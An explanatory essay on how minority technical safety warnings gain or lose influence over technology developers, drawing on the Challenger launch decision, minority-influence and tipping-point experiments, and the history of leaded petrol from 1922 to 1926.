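# How minority technical safety warnings gain or lose influence over majority technology developers

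## Who warns whom, and what it means for a warning to be adopted

A minority technical safety warning is a claim by a few experts that a technology is dangerous, made while a much larger and better-funded community is building and selling it. Public health doctors gave such warnings about lead in petrol in the 1920s, reactor engineers about emergency cooling around 1970, and computer scientists about electronic voting machines from about 2000. A few researchers began to warn about artificial intelligence at around the same time. The builders sometimes changed course but often carried on.

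In 2013 the European Environment Agency published the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of case histories. According to PreventionWeb's summary, people in the historical cases ignored or sidelined the warnings until damage to health or the environment was inevitable. Some companies hid the evidence of risk, and some scientists played it down under pressure from vested interests. In five of the stories, however, somebody responded quickly, with good results.

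### The parties and the terms

This section uses a hypothetical case to define its terms. Forty firms sell a home battery. Six electrochemists find that its cells can catch fire during fast charging, and they ask the firms to reduce the charging speed.

The *warning group* is the small set of people with technical knowledge who say that a technology is unsafe, here the six chemists. The *developers* are the larger community that designs, builds, funds and sells it, here the forty firms, their engineers and their investors. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applies a related term from political science, "epistemic community", to AI researchers. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share a policy project and beliefs about causes. A warning group can be much looser, as the six chemists may agree only about the fires.

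The two parties can also overlap, since one of the six may work for one of the forty. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) distinguishes warnings that come from outside a government, from charities and journalists, from those that its own analysts and diplomats send to their superiors. The same distinction applies in technology. An engineer inside the firm has access to the data and to the people who decide, but could also lose their job over a warning.

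A warning is *adopted* when developers change what they do in the recommended direction. If chemists warn about a fast charger, for example, the firms adopt the warning by slowing the charger. An *override* is a decision to go ahead by people who know of the warning, as when a chief executive reads the chemists' memo and ships the fast charger anyway. It is not an override if the chief executive never saw the memo.

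A warning can be overridden at one level of an organization and never reach the next, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against flying. Forecasters expected about 26 degrees Fahrenheit at launch time, and the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints had never flown below 53. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disputed the reasoning, and one said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. The Thiokol group then left the conference call for about half an hour. A senior vice president asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice. Managers at Thiokol and Marshall had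 overridden the warning, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision knew neither of the original recommendation nor of the engineers' continuing opposition. A Marshall manager testified that he had decided not to report the matter to his superiors.

The same evening illustrates the *burden of proof*, meaning which side must prove its case before people use a technology or stop using it. In the invented case, either the chemists must produce a fire before the firms slow the charger, or the firms must show that fast charging is safe before they sell it. Lund told the commission that his company had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The company could not prove it. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay,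 admitted that he had no data to quantify his fear, and somebody on the call pointed out that hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight launched at 75 degrees. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, explained that the demand was odd because five of the seals held that day, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. The engineers had evidence that the risk was higher, but this did not meet the burden of proof placed on them.

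*Leverage* is the power to withhold something developers need, such as money, a licence, a purchase or labour. An insurer uses leverage, for example, when it refuses to cover any house with a fast charger. It is close to what labour economists call bargaining power, which Belfield, quoting two of them, defines as the "ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree". A warning group may not need leverage of its own if it can convince someone who has it.

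*Dilution* is the weakening of a warning as it spreads, when people keep using its words but ask for less or give the words a wider meaning. For example, all forty firms might sign a pledge of "safe charging" but mean only that cables should be kept tidy. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) addresses the widening of meaning. It draws on the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that words for harm tend to stretch outward to new kinds of thing and downward to milder ones. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It later spread outward to adults in offices and to online messages, and downward to unintentional or one-off acts.

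Stretching a term can do good as well as harm. Fearnley and Habli say its benefits include recognizing overlooked suffering, and its harms include "semantic dilution", which makes severe cases look trivial. They think "safety" in AI has stretched both ways, and decline to say whether that is progress. It seems fair to speak of dilution only where the wider meaning crowds out the original demand. People may also widen a term on purpose to get a hearing. A founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute suggests in *Alignment and safety part one* that the phrase "AI safety" began that way around 2015, as a respectable cover for worries about human extinction.

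### An override does not make a warning right

The Challenger engineers were right about the cold, but a group that issues warnings doesn't gain credibility merely because powerful people decided against it. Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that managers are entitled to hear an engineer out and then decide otherwise.

Christoph Meyer, one of the three who studied warnings of war, came to doubt a claim that journalists often make after catastrophes such as the Rwandan genocide, that leaders disregarded good warnings. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), he asks whether such histories exaggerate the quality of the warnings and underestimate how hard it is to know whom to believe. A chief executive may hear from a dozen qualified and sincere people in a year, each with a different reason to halt the product. Anyone who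 later collects only the warnings that came true will miss the ones it was sensible to reject. "Override" therefore describes a decision and the knowledge behind it here, without implying who had the better argument.

### Five outcomes

Meyer and colleagues argue that asking whether a warning led to effective prevention is too crude a measure of its impact, partly because a warning bundles several claims together. It contains a claim to knowledge (the cells catch fire), a claim to relevance (this concerns your customers) and a claim about action (slow the charger). People can accept one and refuse the next. A scale of five steps leaves room for that:

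1. **Ignored.** The developers change nothing and answer nobody. The forty firms go on selling the fast charger.
2. **Studied.** Developers or their funders pay for research into the danger and otherwise carry on. The firms commission fire tests, and the charger stays on sale.
3. **Accepted in words.** Developers say in public that the danger is real, without changing what they make. The trade association calls fast charging a serious hazard, and next year's model charges just as fast.
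4. **Adopted in weakened form.** Developers do part of what the warning group asked, or do it with large exceptions. The new charger has a speed limit, and a switch that turns it off.
5. **Adopted in practice.** Developers do what the group asked, in the products they actually ship, and keep doing it.

Research on how governments use evidence offers a precedent for scales of this sort. *Knowledge in process?* (de Goede, Putters and colleagues, 2010) describes a seven-rung ladder that Knott and Wildavsky drew up in 1980. It begins with officials receiving and understanding a piece of research, continues through a change in their thinking and an effort to get the findings into policy, and ends with a policy that succeeds. The paper also points out that officials sometimes use research symbolically, to justify a position they hold for other reasons, or cite an ongoing study as grounds for doing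 nothing. These uses do not fit easily on the ladder, and they show why the second step on this report's scale is ambiguous. A study can lead to adoption or substitute for it, and often only what developers do afterwards shows which.

Warnings also don't always move through the steps in order. Developers can jump from the first step to the fifth after an accident, or fall back from the fifth when a competitor skimps on safety, and different firms can be at different steps in the same year. Any placement on the scale should therefore specify the firm and the date.

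It also needs a record of the original demand. Suppose the chemists first asked for slower charging, but after two years of meetings asked only for a warning label. If every firm then prints the label, the developers have fully met the current demand, but most of the danger remains. Measured against the original demand, printing the label is the fourth step at best.

### Did the warning do it?

The scale measures what developers do, and it is harder to establish why they do it. Suppose the forty firms slow their chargers five years after the chemists' paper. The paper may have convinced them, or a cheaper slow component may have come on the market, or the insurers may have acted after fires that had nothing to do with the chemists.

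Sociologists who study protest have the same trouble, which two of them call "the dilemma of causal attribution" (quoted in Suh, 2012, *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*). Suh's best example concerns American legislation on women's issues. Using data from 1956 to 1979, Soule and colleagues found that the link usually drawn between the women's movement and growing support in the legislature was spurious. More women had taken paid work, which had helped both the movement and the status of women.

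Accidents invite a similar mistake. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, no new plant began construction in the United States for decades, and it is tempting to draw a straight line from one to the other. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list whose compilers admit to having checked some entries more thoroughly than others, notes that utilities had already cancelled many planned reactors by then and that safety rules were already tightening. (A "warning sign" in that list is an event that raises concern about a technology. A warning, in the sense used here, comes from people, though people often use an event to press one.)

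It would also be a mistake to assume that a group had no influence just because its proposal failed. In the 1930s the Townsend Movement campaigned unsuccessfully for a pension plan for elderly Americans. Yet Suh, following the sociologist Edwin Amenta, credits the movement with a part in the Social Security Act of 1935, which the Roosevelt government passed in response to the same cause.

Historical cases have no control group, so any test of a warning's influence is limited. The test used here has three questions: what changed, when it changed, and what reason the decision-makers gave. If the change began before the warning, the warning did not start it. If the change came soon after, and the decision-makers cited the warning at the time in minutes, testimony or letters, the warning probably deserves at least part of the credit. Firms may have reason to misstate their motives, however. One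 that fears lawsuits may say it slowed its charger to save money, while one that wants to improve its reputation may say it listened to the scientists. Reasons given in private, or against the speaker's interest, deserve more weight than those in a press release. If the answers to the three questions conflict, the evidence shows only that the developers adopted the measure, and how much the warning contributed remains unknown.

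### How a warning travels

Members of a warning group can persuade colleagues, control research money, go to the press, go to regulators, courts or buyers, found or join firms that develop the technology, or resign. Most groups try more than one.

Persuading colleagues takes the least effort of the ways to get a warning adopted, and needs no leverage if the argument is good enough. Persuasion can also include a threat. Belfield recounts that in April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean science university, because they believed that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. The university soon made clear that it would not do such work.

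Control of research money works more slowly. Whoever awards the grants can fund or refuse to fund tests that developers would rather not run, so both the people giving warnings and the developers can use this kind of influence.

The press can influence developers only through readers who can withhold something the developers need, so its effect depends on what kind of business they are in. Belfield argues that Google, which relies on the public using its services, is more exposed to public feeling than Palantir, a data-analysis company with a few large clients. Regulators, courts and buyers have direct leverage because they can refuse a licence, rule against a developer or withhold an order. A warning group that goes to them does not need to persuade most of the developers. The burden of proof may also differ, because a licensing body can require the maker to show that a product is safe,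 whereas a court will usually require the person who complains to show harm.

Founding or joining a developing firm gives members of the warning group access to its decisions, but also makes them responsible for meeting a payroll and shipping a product. Suh cites the sociologist William Gamson, who used "cooptation" for cases where challengers are included in decision-making but win no concessions, and "preemption" for cases where they win concessions without being included. A warning group that cares only about reducing the danger should prefer preemption.

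The economist Albert Hirschman called resigning "exit" and trying to change an organisation from within "voice". In practice, people combine them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, did so in September 2026, when he left with a public statement that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives", according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026). Non-disclosure agreements can keep others silent even after they leave. A departure also does the employer little harm if a replacement is easy to find, so scarce specialists have more leverage. In April 2018, when AI specialists were very scarce, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. The employees were objecting to military work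 more than giving a technical warning, but they had the same kind of leverage.

### Four questions for each case

The first thing to find out about any case is how many people warned and how many others were competent to judge. People who signed a letter did not necessarily work on the problem. The second is who paid for the research, both the developers' reassuring studies and the warning group's alarming ones, and what research nobody would pay for. The third is how much public attention the warning received, and whether that attention came before or after the developers had committed themselves. The last is whether the content of the warning weakened as it spread and, if so, whether it was weakened by the developers, the press, or the warning group itself in search of allies.

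There are other possible causes besides these four. Belfield uses a list by the political scientist Mai'a Cross of conditions under which expert communities persuade governments. The list includes access to decision-makers, good quantitative data, an early start and a coalition more cohesive than its rivals, but not the size of the group.

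## What experiments show about how large a minority must be

Social psychologists have measured minority influence by seating a few dissenters in a larger group and counting how many of the others change their answers. Physicists and sociologists have asked what share of a population must refuse to change its position before everyone else switches. Their numbers differ a good deal, partly because they measure different things.

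### Two people who call blue slides green

In 1969 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and his colleagues Lage and Naffrechoux tested whether people without any authority could change what others said they saw. Each group had six members, all of whom had first passed a colour vision test. Four were ordinary participants and two were confederates, people secretly working for the experimenters. The group looked at 36 blue slides that differed only in brightness and named the colour of each. The confederates called every slide green in some groups, and in others called two thirds of the slides green and the rest blue.

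Participants facing consistent confederates said green in 8.42% of their answers, according to *Minority Influence* by Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016). With inconsistent confederates, the figure was 1.25%, barely distinguishable from the 0.25% in a control group without confederates. Macmillan's textbook chapter, also titled *Minority Influence*, reports that 32% of participants said green at least once, so about two thirds never did.

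Moscovici and Lage reversed the proportions in 1976. When two consistent confederates sat with four participants, 10.07% of the participants' answers were "green", compared with 40.16% when four confederates sat with two participants. Each participant then judged, alone, colours that shaded gradually from blue to green. Only those who had faced the consistent minority differed from the control group in where they began to see green.

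A minority can be consistent without giving the same answer every time. In a 1974 experiment by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki, some confederates said "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones, or the reverse. These confederates drew more "green" answers from participants than confederates who said "green" every time, and participants thought them more confident. By analogy, the six electrochemists in the battery example might do better to ask for a strict limit on large cells and a looser one on small cells than to condemn every charger in the same words.

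### The engineer who agrees in private

In 1994 Wendy Wood and four colleagues pooled 97 experiments on minority influence. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) wrote in *Self definition defensive processing and influence* that people in these experiments seemed to want to distance themselves from minorities and align themselves with majorities. Minorities therefore won less agreement when experimenters asked directly about the disputed issue than when they measured opinion indirectly. Public answers also moved less than private ones. Moscovici's explanation was that people who openly join a minority become deviants too, but can think its argument over in private without that consequence.

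Suppose an engineer at one of the forty battery firms reads the chemists' paper, finds it convincing, and approves the fast charger at the next meeting anyway. An anonymous survey would count the engineer as persuaded, but the firm has not moved on the five-step scale because it has neither studied the danger nor admitted it. The experiments suggest that this is a normal result of minority influence and need not involve bad faith. A warning group can therefore underestimate its support when people who agree stay silent in meetings, or overestimate its influence when friendly private assurances change nothing about the product. Private agreement becomes useful when something makes it easier to act on, such as a secret ballot, an accident or a new rule.

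These results may not apply directly to experts. Wood and colleagues point out that researchers often define a minority as people with no special competence or status, to distinguish them from experts and political leaders. Six electrochemists should be more persuasive than two strangers who misname a colour. But an engineer who blocks a product may risk a career, while a participant who said green risked only some embarrassment.

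### The naming game

The best-known threshold for the size of a minority comes from the naming game, a model of how people settle on a word. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) uses a version with two words, A and B. Each person has a list that contains A, B or both. At every step, the computer picks a random speaker and a random listener, and the speaker says a word from their list. If the listener already has that word, both people keep only that word. If not, the listener adds it. Members of a *committed minority* speak like everyone else but never change their own lists.

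Take ten people. Ana is committed to A, and the other nine say B. Ana speaks to Ben, who adds A to his list and now carries both words. His next conversation can go three ways:

- He hears B from one of the other eight, or says B to one of them, and goes back to B alone. The probability is 2/3.
- He hears A from Ana, or says A to her, and drops B. The probability is 1/12.
- He keeps both words, with probability 1/4. Usually this is because he has just said A to one of the eight, who now carries both words as well.

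The odds are eight to one that Ben returns to B before he switches to A. If three of the ten people are committed instead of one, his next conversation returns him to B with probability 1/2 and converts him to A with probability 1/4, so the odds fall to two to one. People like Ben also pass A on to others. Once enough people carry both words, A starts to spread even when no committed member is present.

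The share at which this happens is called the *critical mass*. Xie and colleagues calculated that it is just under 10% for a large population in which anybody can talk to anybody. Slightly below the critical mass, about 65% of the population still holds only B, while slightly above it, B disappears among everyone who can be persuaded. Below the critical mass, the time until A wins grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population A never wins in practice. Above it, the time grows with the logarithm of population size, so a million people need only about twice as long as a thousand.

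### Ten groups of people and a switch at 25%

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on people. They divided 194 participants, recruited online, into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the computer paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Partners earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew the size of the group or saw any choices outside their own pair. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always typed a different one.

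Confederates made up between 15% and 35% of each group. In the five groups with fewer than 25% confederates, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, most of the other players switched. Between 72% and 100% switched when confederates made up 25% to 27% of the group, and everyone switched at 31%. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

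This is good evidence that a tipping point exists in such a game, but weaker evidence of where it lies. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, which in a group of 24 is the difference between five people and six. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to be a universal value.

### Why the estimates run from 10% to 40%

Memory explains part of the gap between Xie's 10% and Centola's 25%. In Xie's naming game, a person who holds both names can drop one after a single conversation. Centola's players behaved as if they chose whichever name had been most common over roughly their last dozen rounds, so a few encounters with the new name could not outweigh the old one.

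Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, worked out the mathematics. If people simply repeat whatever they heard last, any committed minority wins eventually, because conversions among the others cancel out and only the committed members pull steadily in one direction. With a memory of three conversations, a person says A when at least two of the last three speakers did. Let *r* be the share of conversations in which people hear A, and *C* the committed share of the population. The old word can survive only if some value of *r* below 1 reproduces itself:

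*r* = *C* + (1 − *C*)(3*r*² − 2*r*³)

Such a value exists only while *C* is at most one ninth, or about 11%. In Centola's simulations, the threshold was 24.3% when agents remembered twelve rounds, and it stayed well below half even when they remembered more than a hundred. If engineers behave at all similarly, years of a product working without incident should make a warning about it harder to spread.

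Other estimates fall well outside this range. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates of 30% to 40% for customs about women in corporate leadership, and of only 0.3% for changes in written English and Spanish. In the paper's own model, people talk in groups and are slower to drop the other word after agreeing on one. When the model was run on recorded contacts among 327 people at a French high school, one committed person sometimes converted everybody. The reluctance to drop words helps the minority because people who keep both words continue to spread the new one.

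The size a minority needs also depends on who its committed members are. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a model in which very active communicators needed about a tenth as many members to change the consensus as a minority picked at random. Partisan divisions between communities made the consensus harder to change.

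Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had AI language models play the game against copies of themselves. The models tended to drift towards one name even when a single copy had no initial preference. Committed agents making up as little as 2% of the population could overturn the weaker name with one model, but overturning the stronger name took as much as 67% with another. In one case the population abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. These were AI agents choosing between letters of the alphabet, so we can learn little about people from the percentages, but they illustrate how far the threshold can move when one option is more attractive.

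Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, question whether a threshold is the right thing to look for. In their simulations, committed agents move around a network by swapping places with neighbours. In many configurations the whole population eventually converted, but the time this took varied. Eventual conversion is of limited use for a technical warning if it comes after the harm the warning was meant to prevent.

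### Where technology differs from a game about names

People value a convention mostly because others follow it. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) uses the philosopher David Lewis's example of a crowded pavement, where it matters little which side you walk on as long as others do the same. Nobody in Centola's experiment earned more from the old name itself, whereas a battery firm earns money from fast charging whether or not its competitors offer it.

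I think this is the most serious obstacle to carrying the threshold over, because it can reverse the last stage of the process.

In Centola's game, a player who kept using the old name after most of the group had switched lost money in nearly every round, and so had a reason to switch. A firm that keeps its fast charger after 39 rivals have slowed theirs may instead gain every impatient customer in the market. Profit would then discourage it from switching, and there may be no critical mass at any size. Centola and colleagues did add a bias towards the old convention to their model, and found that only slightly larger minorities were needed. But their simulated players still gained by matching one another, so the result applies better to habit than to profit.

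Some developers may also be as unwilling to change their minds as the people warning them. In *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks*, Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2012) gave both sides members who never change their opinions. This made full agreement impossible, and the share a minority needed to win over most of the others depended on how many committed opponents it faced.

Centola and colleagues also assume that members of the minority have the same power and resources as everyone else, but a junior chemist rarely has as much of either as a chief executive. In *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, Latane and Wolf (1981) proposed that a group's influence depends on its strength (its status, power and ability) multiplied by its closeness to the target and its number, with each additional person adding less than the one before. In one field experiment, students answered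 questions about newspapers by signing under "Yes" or "No" on sheets that already carried up to 12 signatures for one side. Conformity grew roughly as the cube root of the number of signatures, which implies that a group must grow eightfold to double its effect. The experiment measured pressure from a unanimous majority, so its application to minorities rests on the theory, but it suggests that a warning group may gain more from one respected member with access to the board than from another page of signatures.

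Finally, switching names is free. Xie and colleagues restrict their 2011 model to cases where people lose little by changing their opinion. Redesigning a charger costs money, and the first firm to do it may lose sales. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that in collective problems, those who move first often lose out even when people share reasons to change. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied such a conflict with a laboratory game in which players weighed the benefit of abandoning a norm against the pressure to conform. Tipping points still occurred, and the researchers could predict them from measurable features of the group. For technologies, the tipping point may be a price rather than a number of people. Experts surveyed for *Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth's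 climate by 2050* sometimes placed it where fossil-free products become cheaper than fossil ones.

### What still holds when money and power are unequal

None of the percentages from experiments on choosing names can be applied to decisions about products. For instance, AI safety researchers' share of the field cannot show how close AI developers are to changing course. It is also unclear which group the percentage should be measured against. Six chemists would be a tiny fraction of the battery industry's engineers but 30% of a twenty-person standards committee.

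The gap between private agreement and public conduct also exists in industry, and is probably wider there than in the laboratory, because a developer who acts on a warning can lose income as well as approval. Consistent minorities probably have an advantage in industry too, since that advantage depends on how observers judge a speaker's confidence and not on what the observers earn. But consistency alone probably has only a small effect, since in the laboratory it changed fewer than one in ten answers about the colour of a slide.

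A small minority can still tip the majority where developers gain by matching one another, as with a shared connector or a common test procedure. Leverage over developers can create the same incentive elsewhere. If insurers refuse to cover any house with a fast charger, the last firm selling one no longer wins the customers who want faster charging, and each firm that switches makes it easier for insurers to keep refusing. A few firms switching early might then be enough to bring the rest along, though the chemists' success would depend as much on the insurers as on the number of chemists.

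## Leaded petrol, 1922 to 2021: the industry paid for the evidence

The doctors who objected to leaded petrol in the 1920s had no ally in Washington as powerful as those insurers. No federal agency could keep the fuel off the market, and within a few years its makers were paying for nearly all the research into whether it was harmful.

### What the lead was for

Petrol engines of the time wasted most of their fuel. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, estimated that only about 5% of it did useful work in everyday driving, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). An engine uses fuel more efficiently if the piston compresses the mixture of petrol and air harder before the spark lights it. But with ordinary petrol, high compression made the engine "knock". The mixture burned 60 or 70 times faster than it should, and much of the energy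 heated the cylinder instead of pushing the piston.

In December 1921 a General Motors team under Thomas Midgley found that adding two to four grams of *tetraethyl lead*, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock for about a penny. Other additives worked too. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, quotes a 1922 internal memo in which Midgley called alcohol "the fuel of the future". But lead looked more profitable. In 1923 Midgley calculated that a fifth of the American market, at three cents a gallon, would bring in about $36 million a year.

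Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923. The next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market it. DuPont, a chemical company that owned part of General Motors, was a manufacturer. The companies sold the petrol as "Ethyl", a name that did not mention lead.

### A letter in 1922 and a contract in 1924

On 11 October 1922, William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry at the Public Health Service, warned an assistant surgeon general that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol posed "a serious menace to the public health". He reported several serious cases of lead poisoning among people making the compound, and expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) uses government archives to reconstruct the response. The assistant surgeon general wanted experiments. The director of the division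 that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether the fuel was dangerous. He suggested relying on the industry for data.

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming then asked DuPont's chairman whether the companies had considered public health. Midgley replied that they had given it serious thought and had no experimental data, but he expected the average street to be free of detectable lead. Kovarik adds that other scientists had warned Midgley and Kettering directly, including the Harvard pharmacologist Reid Hunt and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who studied poison gas and car exhaust. The companies therefore overrode the warning when they launched leaded petrol in February 1923, and they had no measurements to answer it with.

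Henderson had been willing to do the measuring when General Motors approached him in March 1922, but he asked for more freedom than the company offered, and it dropped the idea. The Public Health Service had no money for a study, so the federal Bureau of Mines agreed to do one and General Motors paid for it. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions, although the bureau agreed not to give the press progress reports. By June 1924 General Motors had the right to comment on manuscripts. In August the new Ethyl corporation asked for "comment, criticism, and approval", and the bureau agreed, which gave the company a veto over a government agency's findings. Bureau officials kept the word "lead" out of internal letters in case one leaked.

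### The refinery deaths

In the last week of October 1924, men making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Of the 49 who worked there, five died and 35 suffered severe poisoning. Reporters from the *New York Times* later found eight deaths and more than 300 cases of poisoning at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, which the workers called "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. Midgley, who had spent a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning, washed his hands in the fluid at a press conference to try to show that it was safe.

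New York City, Philadelphia and several other cities and states banned the fuel. The Bureau of Mines released its findings the day after the fifth man died, and reported little danger to the public. The findings convinced few critics. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading American authority on industrial lead poisoning, wanted a new investigation by a public body "beyond suspicion".

The deaths at Bayway brought the warning group attention that two years of letters had not, but they provided little evidence of the danger the group had warned about. The men had handled the concentrated compound, while Clark and Henderson feared slow poisoning by exhaust from the diluted fuel. The accident also gave the companies something they could concede, because they could make the factories safer without giving up the product.

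Ethyl stopped distributing tetraethyl lead on 5 May 1925, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). Rosner and Markowitz date the decision to the end of the Surgeon General's conference two weeks later and treat it as a victory for the opponents. Nriagu's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (1998) accepts the earlier date and calls the halt masterful public relations. The company lost about a year of sales in most of the country, but because it stopped before anybody in Washington asked it to, it could present itself as waiting for the scientists.

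### The conference of 20 May 1925

More than 100 people came to Washington for the conference. Cumming opened it by explaining that no federal law would let his service act even if the fuel proved harmful. Henderson replied that if petrol were a food, the government would already have the power to act.

Kettering, Midgley, Frank Howard of Standard Oil and Robert Kehoe, a young physician who advised the company, defended the fuel. Howard called it an "apparent gift of God" that might take a car 50% further on a gallon, and asked whether the companies should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

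Henderson answered with an estimate that a person on a busy street would breathe in roughly half a milligram of lead in ten hours. In that time the person would inhale 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air, which held about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000. Exhaust from leaded petrol would carry about 1.4 milligrams of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide, if none of the lead stuck in the engine. Henderson cited an authority who thought one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all of America's petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of the metal a year. A speaker from the American Federation of Labor wanted the fuel off the market until somebody had established whether it was harmful.

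Hamilton doubted that any precaution could work outside a factory, and asked the chemists to find something else. She said Britain had learned during the war that a solvent used on the fabric of fighter planes was killing workers. It found a substitute after 12 deaths, even though it badly needed the planes. Kettering and his colleagues maintained that nothing else would do. Yet Howard mentioned at the same conference that blends with benzol, another anti-knock fuel, had made up 70% of Baltimore's motor fuel in 1923. He pointed out that benzol was also poisonous, but the company had studied alcohol, which was safer. Much of the evidence of what its researchers knew stayed private until 1991, when General Motors Institute released Midgley's files, according to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*.

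Henderson and Hamilton disagreed with most public health specialists as well as with the industry. Most of the specialists thought it unfair to ban the fuel without firm proof of harm, Rosner and Markowitz write. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, described a survey of 170 men in Detroit who had handled the fuel or the concentrated fluid, which found no clear case of illness caused by either. Emery Hayhurst, an industrial hygienist who spoke for Ohio's health department, argued that 27 months of sales should have revealed any poisonings. He was also a consultant to Ethyl, though few of his listeners can have known it. Earlier that year he had prepared an unsigned editorial for the association's journal that vouched for the fuel's "complete safety".

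The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, pay for their investigation entirely out of public funds, and have them report by the following January if possible. It was the first time that the people responsible for answering the question were not paid by the companies.

### Was the committee's finding reasonable?

The committee's investigators examined 252 men in Ohio and at two lead-using plants elsewhere. Of these, 77 drivers and 57 garage and filling-station workers used or handled leaded petrol, while 36 drivers and 21 garage workers did not. The other 61 men worked with lead dust in factories, and the investigators used them to check that the examination was sensitive enough to detect the effects of lead.

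The study was carefully designed. One physician took each man's work history and assigned him a random number. The other doctors and the laboratories worked from the numbers, mostly without knowing who had used which fuel. They looked for lead in the men's faeces, for the stippled red blood cells that lead produces, and for forearm weakness.

The clinical examinations found definite symptoms among the factory workers but no decisive sign of lead poisoning among the men exposed to leaded petrol, who had typically used it for about two years. Other measurements showed some warning signs. Dust from the Dayton garage that used leaded petrol contained 3 to 23 milligrams of lead per gram, compared with about 2 at most in the city's own garage, which did not use it. The investigators also found that some lead was accumulating in the men's bodies. In January 1926, the seven members of the committee,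 Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), concluded in the same bulletin that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that the states regulated it.

The study's conclusion was sound as an answer to whether two years of exposure made working men visibly ill. It was also reasonable for anyone who thought a product may stay on sale until someone proves it harmful. But the data could not show that the fuel was safe. The subjects were all adult men who were well enough to work, and the examinations took about two weeks. Leaded petrol had never exceeded 5% of sales in Dayton or Cincinnati, so the study could not show what would happen if most cars burned it. Kovarik puts its later share of the American market at 90%.

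Nobody knew how much lead was in street air either. Hunt, who had warned General Motors in 1922 and now sat on the committee, made a "very tentative" estimate of 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre, based on an Ethyl test in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. City air in the 1960s held about 1 microgram, 50 times as much, though by then there was far more traffic. Henderson's half a milligram a day works out at over 100 micrograms per cubic metre, which looks far too high for ordinary city air, even if he had the worst streets in mind.

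The committee listed most of these limits. It wrote that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body causes poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It added that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and that Congress should pay for it. Congress did not, and the Public Health Service funded no further study. Nriagu writes that newspapers and journals widely reported the finding as a clean bill of health. This coverage diluted the warning that the committee had attached to its reassurance. Sales resumed in June 1926.

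### Kehoe's rule

Kehoe, whom General Motors had hired in 1924 to investigate the poisonings in its factories, set the principle that governed the next 40 years. He told the conference that if anyone showed an actual hazard, the companies would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should give up such a useful material because of opinions. Alan Loeb, who has written the history of this position, calls it the Kehoe rule.

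Leaded petrol stayed on sale while the question of harm was open. To settle the question, critics had to produce proof, which required expensive studies over many years, and the industry offered to pay for them. Even if a study found harm, sales could continue while the industry pointed to a weakness in it, as every study has one, and commissioned another.

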